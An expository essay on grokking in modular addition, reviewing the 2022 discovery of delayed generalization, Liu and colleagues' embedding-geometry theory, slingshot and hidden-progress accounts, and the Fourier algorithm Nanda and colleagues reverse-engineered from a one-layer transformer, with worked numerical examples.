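# The Fourier circuit for modular addition and theories of delayed generalization

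## Delayed generalization on modular addition, and what a theory could take from a circuit

In grokking, or delayed generalization, a neural network fits its training data early but stays near chance on unseen data, and becomes accurate on that data only much later, sometimes after a thousand times as much training. Researchers at OpenAI reported it in January 2022 on small arithmetic tasks. Modular addition has since become the standard task, partly because other researchers soon worked out how a trained network does it. The network turns the numbers into angles, combines the angles and reads off the sum. The part of the network that does this is called a circuit, which means the weights and activations that carry out one identifiable computation.

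There are now several theories of why generalization comes so late. Some grew out of the discovery of the circuit. How much each theory needed that discovery is harder to say, and depends on what "needed" means.

### The task and its vocabulary

Modular addition is clock arithmetic. On a dial with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, a hand that starts at 5 and moves forward four hours ends at 2, because 5 + 4 = 9 and 9 divided by 7 leaves remainder 2. The task maps a pair (a, b) to the remainder of a + b after division by a number p, usually a prime. There are $p^2$ pairs, or 49 when p = 7. Experiments use larger primes. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used p = 113, which gives 12,769 pairs. They trained on 30 percent of these, about 3,830, and held out the rest to measure generalization.

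A network can learn the training pairs by memorizing each one or by finding the operation that generates them all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that both solutions fit the training data perfectly. Only the operation also gives correct answers on the held-out pairs.

The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries that are all zero except for a 1 in that number's place. With p = 7, the number 2 is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Any two of these vectors are equally far apart, so the encoding doesn't show that 3 comes after 2, or that 6 and 0 are neighbours modulo 7. The first layer then replaces each one-hot vector with an embedding, a list of adjustable values specific to that number, and any order among the embeddings comes from training.

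The network outputs p scores, called logits, one for each possible answer, and its answer is the one with the highest logit. The margin is the correct answer's logit minus the largest other logit, and accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. Training minimizes a loss, usually cross-entropy, which converts the logits into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability. Suppose that p = 7, the correct logit is 6 and the six others are all 4. The answer is right, with a margin of 2, but its probability is only 55 percent and the loss is 0.59. A margin of 10 would reduce the loss to 0.0003. Changes to the weights can therefore still reduce the loss long after training accuracy has reached 100 percent, and grokking happens during this period.

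Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, also keeps acting during that stretch. With the settings of Nanda and colleagues, it shrinks each weight by one part in a thousand per step. If the loss gradient did not counteract this, a weight would lose almost two thirds of its size in a thousand steps.

### The discovery of 2022

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named delayed generalization and made the first systematic measurements of it. They studied how networks fill in the blanks of an operation table, which they compared to solving a Sudoku. The operations included addition, subtraction, division and various polynomials modulo 97, and the composition of permutations of five objects (the group $S_5$). The network was always a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not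 counting the embeddings.

Their best-known result concerns division modulo 97, with half the table used for training. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely changed before step 100,000 and approached perfection only near step one million. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines the delay as the ratio of these two times, which here is about a thousand. The held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell again, so by that measure the network got worse for roughly the first tenth of the run.

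That famous curve is for division, not addition, but the difference matters less than it might seem. Every nonzero number modulo 97 is a power of one fixed number, so dividing two of them amounts to subtracting their exponents modulo 96. The two tasks are therefore equivalent for a network that sees the numbers only as arbitrary symbols.

More importantly, Power and colleagues made that run without weight decay, and with a budget of a million steps, to show how late generalization can begin. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking in their own set-up without weight decay or another form of regularization. The findings may well be compatible, because the main runs of Nanda and colleagues lasted 40,000 steps, and the 2022 curve from Power and colleagues was still almost flat at that point. But anyone who thinks weight decay is necessary must still explain that curve.

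Weight decay was the most effective of the many interventions Power and colleagues compared. On the permutation task, it more than halved the training data the network needed, relative to most of the alternatives. Pulling the weights towards their starting values instead of zero also helped, but less. They took this to mean that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit. Noise in the training steps helped too, and the learning rate had to lie within a range of about a factor of ten.

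The amount of training data had the largest effect. When the training set held 25 to 30 percent of the permutation table, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 percent, which compounds to a factor of between five and eight over five points. The time to fit the training data hardly changed and, if anything, shortened. With plentiful data, the training and held-out curves stayed close together and there was little delay. Grokking in these experiments therefore happened near the smallest dataset from which a network could generalize. On some tables the network never generalized, including one for a cubic polynomial where it trained on 95 percent of the entries.

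Power and colleagues also examined the output layer's weights, which have one row for each possible answer. They plotted the rows in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar rows close together. For permutations, the plot showed clusters that matched known subdivisions of the group. For modular addition, it showed a circular arrangement, and a line joining each number to the one 8 higher went around it in order. The structure was clearer in networks trained with weight decay. The circle had been seen by January 2022, but nobody had explained how a network might calculate with it.

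### Waves on the numbers modulo p

The later analysis rests on a way of describing such circles. A wave on the numbers modulo p is a list of p values

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{p} + \varphi\right), \qquad n = 0, 1, \ldots, p-1.$$

The frequency k is the number of times the wave goes up and down in one trip around the dial. It has to be a whole number because p and 0 are the same hour, so the wave must join up with itself there. Changing the phase φ shifts the wave along the dial.

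For p = 7 and phase zero, frequency 1 gives the values 1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22, 0.62. Frequency 2 gives the same values in a different order: 1, −0.22, −0.90, 0.62, 0.62, −0.90, −0.22. When p is prime, every frequency from 1 to p − 1 gives the same set of values in some order, so each frequency amounts to a way of arranging the numbers around a circle. Frequencies k and p − k produce the same cosine, so there are (p − 1)/2 distinct cosines, which is three for p = 7 and 56 for p = 113.

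This may help explain the 2022 t-SNE plot. Modulo 97, a wave of frequency 12 advances by 8 × 12/97 = 96/97 of a full turn whenever the number increases by 8. This is just 1/97 short of a full turn, so numbers 8 apart sit next to each other on the circle. A network that relied on frequency 12 (or on 85, its mirror image) would therefore produce a circle ordered in steps of 8. Power and colleagues did not infer that their network relied on either frequency, and a t-SNE plot is too distorted to establish it.

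The discrete Fourier transform can show whether a list of numbers has periodic structure. Any list of p values is a constant plus a sum of waves, one for each distinct frequency, and the transform calculates the strength and phase of each wave. It turns the p values into p coefficients without losing information. In a list with no pattern, the strength is spread over all the frequencies. If nearly all the strength falls on a few of them, the list has a periodic structure that would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Nanda and colleagues applied the transform to their network's weights and activations and found a handful of strong frequencies, called key frequencies, which the network used to do the addition.

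### Lazy and rich training

General theory also distinguishes between lazy and rich training, whatever the task. In lazy training each weight barely moves, but together these movements add up to a large change in the output. The network then behaves like a linear model, keeping the internal features it started with and learning only how to mix them. In rich training the features themselves change to suit the task. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two with the ways a material deforms. A small force stretches the material without changing its internal structure, while a larger force rearranges that structure.

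Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which changing only a multiplier on a network's output switches it between lazy and rich training. With a large multiplier, training is lazy and the weights hardly move even though the loss falls, while with a small one, training is rich and the weights grow and line up with the directions that matter for the task. Some theories of grokking treat the delay as the time a network spends in lazy training before rich training takes over. This explanation doesn't involve waves, so its relation to the circuit is worth examining.

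### Three ways to need a circuit

A theory can depend on the circuit as its target, as a premise or as a test.

A theory can depend on the circuit as a target, a premise or a test. The circuit is a target when a theorist wants to explain why trained networks use a handful of frequencies instead of all 56, a question that arose only because reverse engineering had revealed the pattern. It is a premise when she calculates how large the weights must be in a network that adds with waves, and compares them with the weights of a network that memorizes the table, to predict which of the two weight decay will favour. It is a test when she argues from general facts about training that useful features begin to grow long before held-out accuracy changes. That argument doesn't involve waves, but to check it on modular addition she has to know which features to watch, and the key frequencies are the obvious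 candidates.

*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) constrained a network to better match the symmetries of modular addition, including periodicity, and the delay before generalization shrank dramatically or disappeared. Periodicity is a property of the task, so anyone who knows that 112 + 1 = 0 modulo 113 could have built it in without examining a trained network. It is therefore unclear whether the circuit served as a test here, although the paper presents such designs as experimental tests of hypotheses from interpretability.

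Other theories seem to hardly need the circuit. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives the length of the delay from three conditions: more than one way to fit the training data, a clear difference in total weight size between those solutions, and training with regularization. The law closely fits the delays for modular addition and multiplication. It also correctly predicts no grokking on a different task, sparse parity, where the size difference is reversed. According to the paper, it makes no difference whether the smaller solution is built from waves.

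The theorists obviously knew about the waves, since they mention them. Dates and citations can establish that much, and they can rule out dependence when a theory came first, but they cannot show that the theory would have failed without the circuit. Philosophers of science have met this problem in another form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) discusses the drift in Mercury's orbit, which Newton's theory did not readily explain. Einstein knew about the drift, but on Elie Zahar's account he did not use it to construct general relativity, so it could still count as a novel success for the theory. Critics object that this makes a theory's standing depend on what its inventor was thinking. Because the derivations for theories of grokking are in print, we can avoid this objection, at least for premises, by removing every statement about waves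 and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

### The positions to be tested

Neel Nanda, who led the reverse engineering, has made the most direct claim for its value. He and Tom Lieberum first published the work in a 2022 blog post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. In a review he later added beneath the post, he wrote that mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can follow, had directly given him "real insights about grokking". Nanda and colleagues (2023) similarly wrote that reverse engineering networks "can be invaluable to understanding their training dynamics".

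In the same review, Nanda says he thinks people often overrate the result. His techniques were very specific to modular addition, and grokking itself is fragile, since a little more or less data makes a network generalize or memorize straight away. He found the insights about grokking much less interesting than the proof that such reverse engineering is possible at all. He also lists four later papers he likes that build on the work or draw on it, including one on grokking and the efficiency of circuits. The list is good evidence of influence, but the review does not discuss whether those papers needed the circuit.

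Simon and colleagues expect a mathematical theory of training, a "learning mechanics", to emerge, and they want it to relate to interpretability roughly as physics relates to biology. Interpretability would supply phenomena definite enough to model, and theory would make interpretability's working assumptions precise and explain how mechanisms form during training. Fourier features in algebraic tasks are one of their examples of a finding that has already stimulated theory. In this report's terms, that is dependence as target. It is a plausible description of theories about why Fourier features appear. It fits less well with a theory of the delay that does not involve those features, because the delay was known before anyone had found the circuit.

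The philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024) draw a different lesson from modular addition. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, they use it to argue against the view that language models are giant lookup tables. They concede that the network looks like one early in training. Later it acquires a general algorithm and the memorized part is pruned away, so they conclude that transformers can learn rules. This seems right as a claim about what is possible, but we can infer little from it about how much of a language model's behaviour comes from rules. Millière and Buckner also note that toy models may differ from language models in architecture, data and size.

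Their account of explanation is more relevant to theories of the delay. They hold that explaining a phenomenon mechanistically means identifying the parts that produce it and showing how they interact, which is different from bringing it under a general law. By that standard, a formula for the length of the delay, however well it fits, doesn't explain the mechanism of grokking. A mechanistic explanation would also have to include what is growing inside the network while held-out accuracy stays flat. A theorist of the kind Simon and colleagues have in mind could reply that the formula explains more, because it also covers tasks on which no network has ever used sine waves.

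## A theory of embedding geometry that predates the circuit

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues proposed a theory in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, released in May 2022. It cannot have depended on the circuit, because Nanda and Lieberum did not post their algorithm until 15 August. An October revision lists the post as related work but uses nothing from it in the derivations. The theory is therefore a useful control, since anything it explains can be explained without knowing how a trained network adds.

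### Parallelograms

Liu and colleagues mostly studied a toy model of ordinary addition, in which the numbers do not wrap around. The model stores a trainable embedding $\mathbf{E}_a$ for each number a. It adds the embeddings of the two inputs and passes the result to a decoder, a small trainable network that produces the answer:

$$(a, b) \mapsto \mathrm{Dec}(\mathbf{E}_a + \mathbf{E}_b).$$

The researchers hard-coded the addition step, so the model only has to learn good positions for the numbers and a way to translate each summed position into an answer.

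Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 = 14 but not 5 + 9. If $\mathbf{E}_5 + \mathbf{E}_9 = \mathbf{E}_6 + \mathbf{E}_8$, the decoder receives the same input for both pairs, so a model that has learned the first also gets the second right. The four embeddings then form a parallelogram, because the segment from $\mathbf{E}_5$ to $\mathbf{E}_9$ has the same midpoint as the segment from $\mathbf{E}_6$ to $\mathbf{E}_8$. Whenever $a + b = c + d$, the embeddings should satisfy $\mathbf{E}_a + \mathbf{E}_b = \mathbf{E}_c + \mathbf{E}_d$.

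Training can produce parallelograms when two training pairs have the same answer. The decoder receives the sum of each pair's embeddings and must give the same output for both pairs. If the decoder always gives different outputs for different inputs, the two sums must be equal. This is a strong assumption about the decoder, since a classifier usually maps a whole region of inputs to one answer.

A small example shows how one parallelogram leads to another. Place the numbers 0 to 5 in the plane as follows:

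| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | (2, 0) | (3, 1) | (4, 3) | (5, 1) |

The embeddings for 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 both add up to (4, 3), and those for 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 both add up to (6, 3). Together, these two equalities imply a third, $\mathbf{E}_0 + \mathbf{E}_5 = \mathbf{E}_2 + \mathbf{E}_3$, where both sides equal (5, 1). If the model then trains on 0 + 5, it will also answer 2 + 3 correctly, even though that pair was not in its training data. The same does not hold for 1 + 4, because its embeddings add up to (5, 5).

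Training on 0 + 2, 1 + 1 and 3 + 3 as well would force all six numbers onto a straight line with equal spacing, where every possible parallelogram exists. The pair 0 + 5 isn't needed for this, so seven of the 21 possible pairs are enough. (Liu and colleagues count eight, but they list 2 + 4 twice.) The decoder still needs at least one example of each sum, and those seven pairs cover only 2, 4 and 6.

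Liu and colleagues measured the structure with a representation quality index, the share of all possible parallelograms that the embeddings form. Equally spaced points on a line score 1, and random points almost certainly score 0. The researchers also predicted accuracy from the geometry by counting as correct every training pair and every pair that a parallelogram connects to a training pair. For the numbers 0 to 9 with one-dimensional embeddings, the prediction closely matched the accuracy of trained models.

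The index is less reliable in other settings. When embeddings have many dimensions, the numbers might line up in one dimension and scatter in the rest. A decoder that ignored the scattered dimensions would generalize even though the index was close to zero. The researchers also tested permutations of three objects, replacing addition with matrix multiplication, and accuracy was higher than the prediction based on parallelograms. They concluded that the models must also have had some other way to generalize.

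### How the embeddings move

To predict when the structure appears, Liu and colleagues borrowed the idea of an effective theory from physics. Such a theory describes behaviour without claiming that its parts match the underlying causes. Theirs replaces the real training loss with a simpler one that leaves out the decoder:

$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\sum |\mathbf{E}_i + \mathbf{E}_j - \mathbf{E}_m - \mathbf{E}_n|^2}{\sum_k |\mathbf{E}_k|^2}, \qquad \frac{d\mathbf{E}_i}{dt} = -\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{eff}}}{\partial \mathbf{E}_i}.$$

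The upper sum covers every case where two training pairs, (i, j) and (m, n), have the same answer. The embeddings are centred on zero and rescaled.

The numerator acts like a set of springs. Suppose $\mathbf{E}_0 = 0$, $\mathbf{E}_4 = 4$, $\mathbf{E}_1 = 1$ and $\mathbf{E}_3 = 2$ in one dimension. The sums $\mathbf{E}_0 + \mathbf{E}_4$ and $\mathbf{E}_1 + \mathbf{E}_3$ should be equal, but they are 4 and 3. If this were the only spring, and we ignored the denominator, the first two embeddings would each fall by 0.25 and the other two would each rise by 0.25, until both sums were 3.5. The denominator keeps the embeddings from shrinking to zero, which would satisfy every equation. Liu and colleagues motivate the springs with a linear decoder that hardly changes while the embeddings move. Two inputs with the same label then attract each other with a force proportional to the distance between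 them.

Close to a solution, the equation becomes linear, $d\mathbf{R}/dt = -\mathbf{H}\mathbf{R}$, where $\mathbf{R}$ lists the embeddings and the matrix $\mathbf{H}$ depends on which pairs are in the training set. The eigenvalues of $\mathbf{H}$ are the rates at which different errors in the arrangement decay. Two of them are always zero, because shifting or stretching all the embeddings together leaves every parallelogram intact. The third, $\lambda_3$, is the decay rate of the slowest error, which shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) in time $1/\lambda_3$. In one comparison, the embeddings took about three such periods to reach the straight line, both in the equation and in a trained network. By then the slowest error should have fallen to about 5 percent of its initial size.

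This could explain the steep rise in training time that Power and colleagues measured near the smallest workable dataset. Fewer training pairs mean fewer springs and a smaller $\lambda_3$, so the structure takes longer to form. If $\lambda_3$ reaches zero, another arrangement also satisfies all the equations, and nothing pushes the embeddings towards the line.

For the numbers 0 to 9 there are 55 pairs, counting a + b and b + a as one. Liu and colleagues calculated the probability that a random training set leaves the straight line as the only solution. It rose sharply at a training fraction of about 0.4, or 22 pairs. In experiments, the number of steps networks needed to reach an index of 0.95 also changed sharply at about 0.4.

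This is a quantitative success, but the test was easy because the models had one-dimensional embeddings and did not have to learn the addition step. Both the prediction and the measurement also concern geometry, not accuracy. Trained models usually formed fewer parallelograms than their training data implied, so the critical fraction seems to mark where perfect structure becomes possible, though a given network may still fail to find it.

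### Four outcomes of training

The effective equation leaves out the decoder, so it cannot predict whether a network will memorize its training data before generalizing. Liu and colleagues studied this experimentally by varying the training settings and sorting the runs into four phases, according to whether accuracy passed 90 percent within 100,000 steps.

| Phase | Fits training data | Generalizes | Delay between the two |
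|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

These runs used 45 of the 55 pairs for training, well above the critical fraction, so a shortage of data does not explain the differences. In one set of runs, the researchers fixed the embeddings' learning rate at 0.001 and varied the decoder's learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.01 and its weight decay from 0 to 10 (0 to 20 for classification). A fast decoder memorized when weight decay was low and ended in confusion when it was high. Grokking occurred in a band between comprehension and memorization.

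The outcome depended on the relative learning rates of the embeddings and the decoder. With a fast decoder and slow embeddings, the model memorized. With an extremely slow decoder, it generalized, but late, because the decoder took so long to train. Comprehension required the embeddings to learn faster than the decoder, though not too much faster. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a competition in which a fast decoder can fit the training pairs however the numbers are arranged, and disrupts the formation of structure as it does so. On this view, grokking is largely a result of poor tuning.

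They found a similar pattern in a transformer that learned addition modulo 53. The transformer grokked when the embeddings and the rest of the network had the same training settings, and weight decay on the decoder alone made it generalize much earlier. Strong dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, cut the time to generalization to under 1,000 steps and removed the delay. The October revision adds a non-arithmetic example, in which a network with unusually large initial weights grokked while learning to classify handwritten digits from only 1,000 images.

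### A circle without an algorithm

Liu and colleagues also tracked the transformer's embeddings during training using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which points vary most. They saw no structure while the network was memorizing. By the time it generalized perfectly, the embeddings of the numbers formed a circle, and the first few components were enough for 99 percent accuracy. They had therefore already connected generalization to structured representations without the circuit. But because they did this partly by looking inside networks, their theory is a baseline for judging what the circuit added, not what interpretability in general added.

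They did not explain how a network gets from the circle to the sum, because they had built the addition step into their toy model. The parallelogram condition also cannot hold exactly once numbers wrap around. If it held for all pairs with the same sum modulo $p$, the step from each number to the next would be the same vector $\mathbf{b}$. But $p$ steps lead back to the start, so $p\mathbf{b} = 0$. Then $\mathbf{b} = 0$, and all the embeddings would coincide.

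A circle avoids this by breaking the condition. For example, the numbers modulo 7 can be spaced evenly, in order, around a circle of radius 1. The pairs (0, 2) and (1, 1) both have the answer 2, and their summed embeddings point in the same direction but have lengths 1.25 and 2. The pair (3, 6) also has the answer 2, since 9 leaves remainder 2, but its sum points in the opposite direction. A decoder therefore has to give the same answer for clearly different inputs.

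Liu and colleagues recognized part of the problem, noting that a decoder might divide the plane into slices, like a pizza, and give one answer throughout each slice. They suggested that a broader theory could measure distance as the decoder does, but did not develop one. The algorithm that Nanda and Lieberum found supplies the missing step by specifying how a network combines two positions on a circle into the position of the sum.

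Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, raised a different objection. Gromov accepted that the encoder and decoder compete in the toy model of Liu and colleagues, but found grokking in a two-layer network with no learnable encoder. This result is less decisive than it sounds, because the network's first layer has a trainable list of weights for each input and adds the two lists. That looks very much like a learned embedding, though with separate tables for a and b. The objection is more persuasive against competition as an explanation of grokking, because Gromov explains grokking without it, arguing that once the training loss is low enough, the network can reduce it further only by starting to learn the right features.

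### Slingshots and hidden progress

Two other accounts appeared in the summer of 2022, and neither used the circuit. *The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2022) traced grokking to an instability in Adam, the optimizer in most grokking experiments. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients plus a small constant, ε. When the gradients become tiny late in training, a small ε lets the steps stay large, and training can become unstable where the loss is sharply curved.

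Thilak and colleagues trained a transformer on division modulo 97 without weight decay. It fitted the training data by about step 300, but held-out accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000. In between, the weights of the last layer grew rapidly while the internal features hardly changed. Then the training loss spiked, the network got some training examples wrong, the last layer stopped growing and the features changed quickly. This cycle, which they call a slingshot, repeated many times. Without regularization, grokking happened almost only at the start of slingshots. Raising Adam's ε parameter to $10^{-5}$ removed both the slingshots and grokking, and the network had still not generalized after 500,000 steps.

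This may explain the curve that Power and colleagues obtained without weight decay, because the task was the same and the network was similar. It is much weaker as a general account of grokking. Thilak and colleagues found that weight decay produced similar generalization much sooner, without clear slingshots. They suspected that weight decay helped by stopping the weights from growing without limit, an idea that later weight-norm accounts develop. They also said they had no satisfactory theory of why slingshots occur. Gromov's network later grokked under plain gradient descent with no regularization, so slingshots cannot be necessary for grokking.

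Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied sudden learning on a different task, sparse parity. The input is a list of n values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k matter. With n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 possible sets of positions, and a guess with two of the three positions right does no better than chance. Accuracy typically stays flat for a long time and then jumps, which looks like a random search that finally succeeds.

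The evidence is strongly against random search. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but Barak and colleagues never saw this in a million runs. They proved for certain networks that the average gradient is slightly larger for the inputs that matter, so training can gradually amplify them while accuracy stays near chance. They call this difference a "Fourier gap", but their Fourier analysis breaks functions of bits into parities rather than waves on a circle.

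Barak and colleagues defined a progress measure as any function of the state of training that helps to predict how long is left until the network succeeds. One of their measures was the largest change in any weight since the start of training. Weights on relevant inputs drift roughly in proportion to the number of steps, whereas random fluctuations grow only with the square root of that number, so the measure reveals the drift while the loss is still flat. The definition is so broad that, as they point out, the step count itself would qualify for a program that checks every possible subset in a fixed order.

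Most of these experiments used fresh examples at every step, so there was no fixed training set to memorize. When Barak and colleagues used small fixed training sets and suitable weight decay, they observed grokking. The paper on the norm-separation law reports no grokking on sparse parity, so whether it occurs evidently depends on the set-up.

Nanda and colleagues credit Barak and colleagues with introducing progress measures. They contrast that theory-led approach with their own, in which they reverse-engineered a trained network and derived the measures from what they found. The general idea of a progress measure therefore did not come from the circuit, but the specific measures for modular addition did.

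## The Fourier algorithm found in a one-layer transformer

Adding the positions of two numbers on a circle can give different results for pairs with the same modular sum, a problem that Liu and colleagues left open. The algorithm that Nanda and Lieberum posted in August 2022 solves it by multiplying coordinates. The right combination of these products gives one position rotated by the angle of the other, which depends only on the sum. Lieberum had reduced the task to a one-layer transformer and noticed that its activations were strikingly periodic. Nanda then worked out the algorithm from the weights. Nanda and colleagues published the full analysis in January 2023.

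### The network

The input consists of three symbols: a, b and an equals sign. Each symbol's embedding has 128 values. Four attention heads carry information from a and b to the position of the equals sign. Each head takes a weighted average of the information at the two positions, with weights that depend on a and b. The result goes to a layer of 512 neurons, known as the MLP. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A final linear map converts the 512 activations into 113 logits.

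Nanda and colleagues trained this network on 30 percent of the pairs modulo 113 for 40,000 epochs, using every training pair at each step. They used AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately, with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1. The network generalized after around 10,000 epochs. Its final loss on held-out pairs was $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.9999998 for the correct answer.

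Two checks simplified the analysis. Only 0.1 to 0.4 percent of the equals sign's attention went to itself, and removing that attention made no difference. The network also has a connection that bypasses the neurons. Deleting it left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss almost fourfold, to $9.1 \times 10^{-7}$, but the original loss was so small that the researchers ignored the connection. Deleting the attention heads raised the loss to 24.3, well above the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability.

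### The algorithm step by step

For a frequency k, let $w = 2\pi k/p$. The embedding first turns a into the pair $\cos(wa), \sin(wa)$, the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for b. This is easy because an embedding can store any function of its input.

The attention heads and neurons then combine the two positions:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

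These are the coordinates of the sum. Taking the remainder modulo p requires no separate step, because adding p to the sum moves the position around the circle exactly k times, back to where it started.

Finally, the output map computes a score for every possible answer c:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. For any given c, $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are fixed numbers, so the network can store them as output weights. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these scores over the key frequencies. Only the second step, the multiplication, requires more than lookup tables and weighted sums.

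Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. Frequency 1 places 5 at five sevenths of a turn, with coordinates (−0.223, −0.975), and 4 at four sevenths, with coordinates (−0.901, −0.434). The first identity gives 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223, and the second gives 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. The point (−0.223, 0.975) lies at two sevenths of a turn, which is the position of the number 2. The scores for all seven answers are then as follows:

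| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum of 1 and 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| Sum of all three | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

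Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer, 2, but its score is only 0.38 higher than those of its neighbours 1 and 3. At frequency 2, the next-highest scores belong to 5 and 6, which scored badly at frequency 1, so adding the two rows increases the margin to about 1.60. With all three frequencies the margin is 3.5, and all the wrong answers have the same score.

The effect is much greater modulo 113. Any single frequency gives a margin of only 0.0015, because some wrong answer always sits next to the right one on the circle. At frequency 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. Frequency 35 gives that answer −0.990, which rules it out, but both frequencies give high scores to an answer off by 16 (0.994 and 0.961). Frequency 52 gives that one about −0.65. The trained network's five frequencies would give a margin of 2.41 if they had equal strength. To reach a margin of 10, a network would have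 to multiply its scores by about 6,500 with one frequency, but only by about four with those five. Larger outputs generally require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes.

### Waves in the weights and activations

The first evidence that the network used this algorithm was its periodicity. When Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the embeddings, only six of the 56 frequencies had appreciable strength. Five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) also mattered in the later layers, and these are the key frequencies. The logits had the same structure. A table of values for all pairs (a, b) breaks down into 12,769 components, most of which are a wave in a multiplied by a wave in b. Only 20 components were significant in the logits, and these were the four products of sines and cosines at each key frequency.

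The second line of evidence is the map from neurons to logits, a matrix with 113 rows and 512 columns but a rank of approximately 10. The logits depend almost entirely on ten weighted combinations of the neurons' activations, one for the cosine and one for the sine of each key frequency. An approximation that keeps only these ten differs from the real matrix by less than 0.55 percent of its size.

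The algorithm predicts what each combination should contain. For the cosine at frequency 14, Nanda and colleagues found

$$44.6\cos(wa)\cos(wb) - 43.6\sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

where the identity requires two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. Across the ten combinations, a single term of the predicted form explained between 93.2 and 98.2 percent of the variance. A weighted sum of five cosines, $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, explained 95 percent of the variance in the logits. This is a striking compression, because the full table holds more than 1.4 million logits and the approximation has only five adjustable numbers.

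For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with waves of one frequency and their products explained more than 85 percent of the variance in activation. The output weights of these neurons contained the same frequency and almost nothing else. Frequency 14, for example, had 44 such neurons. The network therefore runs several copies of the algorithm in parallel, largely in separate groups of neurons.

Attention performs part of the multiplication. Each head's weight on a was approximately one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b, a formula that explained 98 to 99 percent of the variance. Two heads, at frequencies 35 and 52, averaged information that consisted mainly of waves at the same frequency as their weights. Multiplying the weights by these waves gives the products that the identities need, along with some other terms. The other two heads both used frequency 42. Their weights varied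 in opposite ways while their outputs were nearly the same, so the variation cancelled out, and together they mainly made the key waves stronger. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these two heads compensate for weight decay, which keeps the embeddings small.

That leaves frequencies 14, 41 and 42 without a head that multiplies for them. Their products presumably come from the ReLU neurons.

### What the interventions established

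The evidence so far comes from fitting formulas to the network. A formula can fit well and still miss something the network relies on, so Nanda and colleagues also changed parts of the network and measured the loss again.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with the fitted formulas | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ parts of the activations | $5.5 \times 10^{-8}$ |
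| Keep only the ten combinations of activations | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Remove the ten combinations and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | $7.2 \times 10^{-8}$ |

Removing any single key frequency from the logits also caused a significant increase in loss, whereas removing any other single frequency did no harm. Removing all the components outside the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70 percent. (The researchers later turned these two kinds of removal into measures of progress during training, called excluded and restricted loss.)

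The 70 percent figure overstates the effect, because the network was already almost certain of every answer. It matters more that so much could be removed without harming performance. The most persuasive result is the loss of 5.27 without the ten combinations, which is worse than the loss from treating all answers as equally likely. Together, these results show that the network needs those ten combinations and almost nothing else.

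Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, gave similar results with three or four key frequencies each. Removing the key frequencies raised each network's loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing everything else lowered it. The fit was less uniform when the researchers also varied the amount of data, the modulus, the depth and the type of regularization. Cosines usually explained more than 84 percent of the variance in the logits, but only 64 percent in one network trained on 80 percent of the pairs and 71 to 74 percent in three networks trained with mild dropout. Nanda and colleagues still concluded that every network that generalized with weight decay used "some variation" of the algorithm, which may be true but is a loose claim.

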